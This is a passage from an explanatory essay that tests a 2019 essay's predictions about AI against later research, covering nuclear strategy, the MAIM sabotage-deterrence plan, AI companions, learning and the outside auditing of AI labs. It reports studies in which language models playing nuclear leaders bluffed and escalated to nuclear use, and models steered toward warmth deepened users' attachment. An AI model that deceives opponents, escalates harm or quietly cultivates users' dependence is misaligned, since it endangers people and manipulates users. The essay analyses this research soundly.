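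Secrecy can also change p. Frightened leaders might raise their estimate from 30 percent to 50 percent, which would justify a strike if the threshold is 40 percent but not if it is 70 percent. The rival makes the same calculation, and its own estimate rises if it expects frightened neighbors to attack. Opacity can therefore make a strike more or less likely, and the essay leaves open which effect is stronger. A state that does not know what its rival has may also not know what to strike, which these numbers do not take into account.

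### The security chapter and Nye's review

In the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher add that states may not understand even their own weapons. In another passage that Gizmodo quotes, they write that because AI systems change as they learn, the powers that use an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is." So even if rivals honestly disclosed what they knew about their weapons, some uncertainty would remain.

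Hidden capabilities also make it harder to tell who is ahead. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels quotes the book's question about when superiority stops being meaningful. Most of the recommendations he reports do not depend on the answer. The book recommends that rival leaders speak regularly and compare their military doctrines, and that nuclear states protect their command and early-warning systems from cyberattack. It also recommends that rivals agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis. More time would let leaders discover a false alarm before their estimate of p crossed the threshold, without either side having to reveal a weapon.

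Other recommendations are harder to reconcile with the argument. The book calls for competition within "verifiable limits," although Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had argued that secrecy makes control elusive. It also recommends that states automate their defenses while keeping humans in control, but Schmidt admitted at the Council on Foreign Relations that people may not have time to decide in an active cyberwar.

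Nye (2021), in *Our AI Odyssey*, was more definite about preemption than the essay. He expected strong incentives to strike first and escalate too early, even if militaries tried to keep a human "in the loop" for each decision. He linked this danger less to secrecy than to autonomous weapons, which leave people less chance to intervene in time.

On arms control, Nye noted that drone swarms are harder to verify than missiles and that the algorithms guiding them are even more elusive. He thought governments might still restrict autonomous targeting, and he wanted them to keep automatic systems away from nuclear weapons. He also wished the book had gone further in suggesting solutions. On decision time, for instance, the book asks adversaries to "endeavor to agree on a mechanism" and leaves the design to them.

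### From talks to the threat of sabotage

Kissinger and Allison argued in their 2023 article that negotiators cannot simply copy nuclear arms control, because private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital and hard to observe, and it advances too fast for talks that last decades. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet privately, perhaps around a summit in San Francisco that November, and tell each other how they assessed the risks and what their countries were doing about them. Scientists from both countries would advise the two leaders. An agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would come later.

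Rivals risk less by discussing safeguards than by discussing weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other how they protected their arsenals from rogue actors, because each would suffer if the other failed. The best thing for an inspection agency to inspect is probably the computing hardware that large models require. Kissinger and Allison wanted American rules for tracking it.

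The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a political difficulty for Washington, which would be asking for Beijing's help in controlling the spread of AI while enforcing export controls aimed at China.

Schmidt's later plan, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), relies more on threats. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even missiles. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter the attempt.

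Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. In effect, MAIM tries to keep the peace through the threat of preemption, which the 2019 essay treated as a danger. It is also hard to reconcile with the inevitability premise that Schmidt endorsed six years earlier, because it assumes that rivals can stop at least the most ambitious AI projects.

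Deterrence works only if rivals can see each other's AI projects. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists transparency about AI infrastructure among the requirements for stability, along with clear escalation protocols and data centers far from cities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing the projects is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognize when a rival is approaching the critical threshold.

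The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that it is unclear which developments should trigger sabotage and whether sabotage could prevent progress. These objections are serious because satellite photographs of a data center do not show what the computers inside are learning. A state that guesses wrong may act too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the plan, answers that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a sole owner of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. That makes the motive plausible, but a strong motive to attack combined with poor information is close to what worried Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher in 2019.

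*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software capable of any intellectual task. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Schmidt has also suggested a more modest "no-surprise" treaty, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. States would agree not to test in secret, since a rival that detected such a test might react to it. The treaty could reduce false alarms without requiring them to explain how their systems work.

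### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to study what AI systems do when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

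Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, so they could bluff. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

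GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one of those games, it showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited that record when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent.

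The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and they had no human answers for comparison.

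The two studies' results differ partly because Payne's percentages are shares of whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, which is still far below Payne's figures. Some of the remaining gap may exist because his games also had winners and losers, and opponents that escalated in return.

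Both studies test AI as a decision-maker or adviser, and neither compares hidden capabilities with disclosed ones. They are relevant to the book's case for human control but do not answer the essay's question about preemption. Researchers could test that question by running the same simulated crisis with each side's weapons disclosed and then concealed, and comparing how often a player strikes first.

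### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China agreed on one principle in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, describes this in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

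The joint statement is a political commitment, not an arms-control treaty with inspections. Leaders have reason to keep it, since few would want to lose control of their arsenal to a machine. They also have some reason to break it. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still supply the warning of an attack and the list of responses from which a president has minutes to choose.

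## Digital companions, reliance on machines and the proposed safeguards

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's second example of what AI may change comes from the home. In The Atlantic, they start with Google Home and Amazon's Alexa, voice assistants that millions of households already had in 2019, and predict roughly this sequence:

1. The devices learn their owners' preferences and use them to shape their answers.
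2. As they improve, they become more intimate companions.
3. People develop feelings for them that AI cannot return.
4. In many parts of the world, digital companions may replace parents, friends and teachers as the main source of company and knowledge, starting in early childhood.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher add that people will become less inquisitive as they leave more of the search for knowledge to AI. They also say the technology creates an unprecedented ability to monitor people and shape the information they receive.

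This part of the essay appealed even to readers who disliked the rest. Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* dismisses AlphaZero's success as the result of searching a large but closed game, yet shares the essay's worry about digital companions. The essay gave little evidence for this worry beyond people naming their robot vacuum cleaners and ranking their phones as their most important possession. Researchers have since tested several steps in its argument.

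### From preferences to attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to the first three steps. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations and the others a model that could not.

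The models also differed in how much they acted like a friend to the user. Kirk and colleagues had found a pattern of internal activity that makes the model talk in a warm, confiding way. They multiplied this pattern by a number, λ, and added the result to the model's activity. At λ = +1 the model joked, expressed emotion and claimed experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

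Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the model's memory of them at 84 out of 100 when it had access to past conversations and 33 when it did not. But it did not make the conversations more engaging, and it moved people's view of the model from "tool" toward "friend" by only 3 points, compared with 14 points for a friendly style. People thought the friendlier models were more personalized even when those models had no memory of them. Over a month, the essay's first step did little to bring about the second, and a companion's manner mattered much more than what it had learned about its owner.

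The evidence for attachment is better. The friendly models, compared with the colder ones, raised participants' sadness at ending the conversations by 6 points out of 100 and their sense of being understood by 10 points. When the study ended, 44 percent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

Friendly models were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more will come to want the model more while liking it less. Attachment was strongest at moderate friendliness, around 0.5 on the scale λ. The median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a model set to λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment.

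These are modest average effects in adults. The essay treats it as settled that AI cannot return the feelings, but the experiment did not address that question.

### How many people use AI for company

The fourth step is a prediction about whole societies, and surveys are the best available check on it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) covers a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. The Pew Research Center has surveyed teenagers (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026) and adults (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

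| Source | Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | As a companion | 33% |
| NPR | Ages 9 to 17, US | For schoolwork, and also for company or when in distress | Nearly two-thirds |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13 to 17, US | For emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13 to 17, US | For casual conversation | 16% |
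| Pew Research Center | Adults, US | For emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, US | For companionship | 4% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the spread. The JED Foundation's category covers far more than friendship, since it includes pupils who turn to a chatbot when they are anxious or overwhelmed. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive. Timing may matter too, since Pew questioned its teenagers in the autumn of 2025. Young adults are more like the teenagers than like older adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a figure for them that is twice the adult average.

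None of this shows that AI has become anyone's main source of company. In the Gallup survey, about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and they generally felt these friendships were their strongest. The surveys also didn't cover the age group that the prediction is mostly about, since the youngest children in them were 9. A Common Sense Media survey, also reported by NPR, found that almost half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. Nobody in these surveys had grown up with one from early childhood, so the fourth step is still a forecast.

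The essay also predicted that AI companions might spread further in Japan than in the West, partly because Shinto attributes spirits to objects. About 35 percent of young people in Japan use AI daily, according to Gault, compared with 20 percent in the United States, Canada and Britain. But the figure is about the same in Italy and higher in Brazil. These numbers cover every use of AI, not just companions, so they are a weak test, but they provide no evidence that Shinto makes much difference.

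### Loneliness

In the Gallup survey, young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness. AI could be making them lonelier, or lonely people could be turning to AI, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the most common services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

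The two-week group also saw more people in person. Surprisingly, few of these users had been looking to ChatGPT for company, and for 84 percent the most frequent use was productivity. Some wrote that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. "The Metamorphosis" predicted that people would drift apart because machines would become intimate. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a more ordinary route, in which a useful machine removes small reasons to talk to other people.

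Participants' mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. The study has some weaknesses. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people most attached to it.

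Trials that give people a chatbot have found smaller effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that friendly models neither helped nor harmed social health compared with cold ones.

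These findings can all be right, because adding a few minutes of assigned chat a day is a smaller change than losing an assistant used for many everyday tasks. The benefit of giving up AI was also greater for people with older ChatGPT accounts, which fits the idea that the effect builds up slowly.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also predicted that digital assistants could relieve the loneliness of the elderly. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomized trials with 190 people in all. The average result favored the AI, but the uncertainty was so wide that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

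### Learning, skill and curiosity

The essay predicted both a "learning bonanza" and a loss of inquisitiveness. Whether people learn more or less with AI seems to depend a good deal on what they ask it to do.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI. The group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56 percent. A week later its lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this smaller gap could more easily be due to chance. They also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a similar gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

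Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9 percent of them used it only to do the work for them, and graders rated their first essays far above those of students without AI. When they wrote unaided a week later, they no longer had an advantage. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were probably fewer than ten such students and they chose to work that way. It agrees with other experiments that Contractor and Reyes review. In four of six, steering learners toward using AI as a tutor raised their later scores.

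*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In a randomized experiment, 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that would supply the solution if they typed "answer?" The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it did worse on three further problems and gave up more readily. Losing the assistant suddenly may have discouraged them, but they also had less reason to practice while using it.

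*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' math work in ordinary courses before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised but remembered less in supervised tests. Nobody had assigned them to use AI, so other changes over those years may have contributed. But the speedup did not appear under supervision, which makes AI a likely cause.

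Results for working professionals are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library scored substantially worse on a test taken without AI. That may be a problem for training, because beginners have the most to lose by skipping practice.

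None of these experiments measured curiosity, which was the essay's concern. The closest evidence is mixed. People gave up sooner on fractions, but Contractor and Reyes' students spent slightly more of their time reading and searching when they had AI, and seemed to enjoy the task more. A student who lets a machine write an essay has learned less about that topic, but it is unknown whether the student will ask fewer questions in ten years.

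### Power over information

Some indirect evidence supports the claim that AI gives its owners power over what people believe. Kirk and colleagues' friendly models made participants about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, even though the assigned conversations were about personal matters or British politics. The researchers had changed only one number in the model's settings, and a company could make a similar change for all its users at once, perhaps without their noticing. Participants were also comfortable telling the model about themselves, scoring 68 out of 100 on average, so the essay's concern about privacy looks sound.

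This falls far short of showing that companies or governments are using companions to suppress ideas. Computer engineer Eric Holloway, quoted in Mind Matters, imagined a villain who persuades everyone that an AI is superhumanly intelligent and then secretly feeds it the answers. The danger he describes comes from people's trust in the machine and would exist even if it were not very capable.

Governments can monitor people without digital companions. In The American Prospect, Whittaker and Suchman criticize the 2021 book for leaving out police use of AI to track protesters, which they say is well documented.

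### What became of the five suggestions

The essay ends with five ideas its authors had discussed. They describe each in a phrase or two and do not say who should carry it out.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher suggested programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, especially about "the bounds of reality." This followed from Kissinger's concern in 2018 about children learning values from algorithms. Developers have instead let their models discuss such questions. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, had a section titled "No topic is off limits." Anthropic wrote in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it wanted them to approach moral questions with the rigor and humility they would bring to open empirical ones.

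The idea was probably a poor one anyway. Someone would have to decide which questions count as philosophical, which is the kind of control over information the essay warns about. Refusing to answer those questions would also not prevent the kind of influence Kirk and colleagues found, which came from the model's friendly manner, not the assigned topics.

Human involvement in "high-stakes pattern recognition," such as reading X-rays, has worked much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without AI. The AI-supported group did not have more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12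 percent less common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The radiologists stayed involved, as the essay recommended, but interim results showed a 44 percent cut in their reading workload, as ecancer noted in January 2026. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added. A regulator would need to know that before making their involvement compulsory.

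The third suggestion was to build simulations in which AI could practice "defining for itself" what is ethical, reasonable or harmless. The closest training method is probably constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its own answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and those choices guide further training.

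But people write the principles, so the model practices applying values that others have defined. That may be for the best. Kissinger's 2018 article for The Atlantic had asked whether AI should become the arbiter of disputed words such as "ethical" and "reasonable," and a year later "The Metamorphosis" proposed letting it practice for that role.

Outside auditing of AI companies has begun only recently, and the companies set the terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four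 organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's staff may have similar access, but they lack a bank examiner's state authority. The essay also mentions "correcting" AI when it gets human values wrong. An outside assessor can report such a failure, but the company has to retrain the model.

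Much of the proposed new field of "AI ethics" already existed. Researchers had held the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing in early 2018, more than a year before the essay. Whittaker and Suchman, who both worked on such questions, wrote that the book's claim to fill a gap in the debate required ignoring an extensive academic and journalistic literature.

The comparison with bioethics is more useful than the call for a new field, because bioethics has institutions that can refuse permission. Zhao and colleagues needed approval from Stanford's ethics board to ask 625 people to stop using chatbots, while a company generally needs no such approval to make its chatbot friendlier for hundreds of millions of people.

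### The commission of thinkers

In 2018, Kissinger's own main proposal was a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision for AI. He wanted the country to relate AI to "humanistic traditions." He complained that governments were more likely to study its uses in security and intelligence than its effects on the human condition.

Two months later, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt later chaired, to consider how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. Whittaker and Suchman describe its members as technology executives, military and intelligence professionals, and elite academics. The commission's final report, in March 2021, proposed the $40 billion investment and warned that the United States had to keep its lead in AI or risk being eclipsed by China. The report discussed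 privacy and civil liberties, but mainly in connection with national security. It was serious work on the subject that Kissinger thought governments would study anyway.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher apparently felt that something was still missing. Later in 2021, in a Wall Street Journal article that MIT News summarizes, they called for a commission "administered by the government but staffed by many thinkers in many domains." By then Schmidt had started the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he funded himself and staffed with many people from the earlier commission. He modeled it on a project that Kissinger had led for the Rockefellers in the 1950s. According to Whittaker and Suchman, Kissinger had used that project to argue for a vast increase in military spending.
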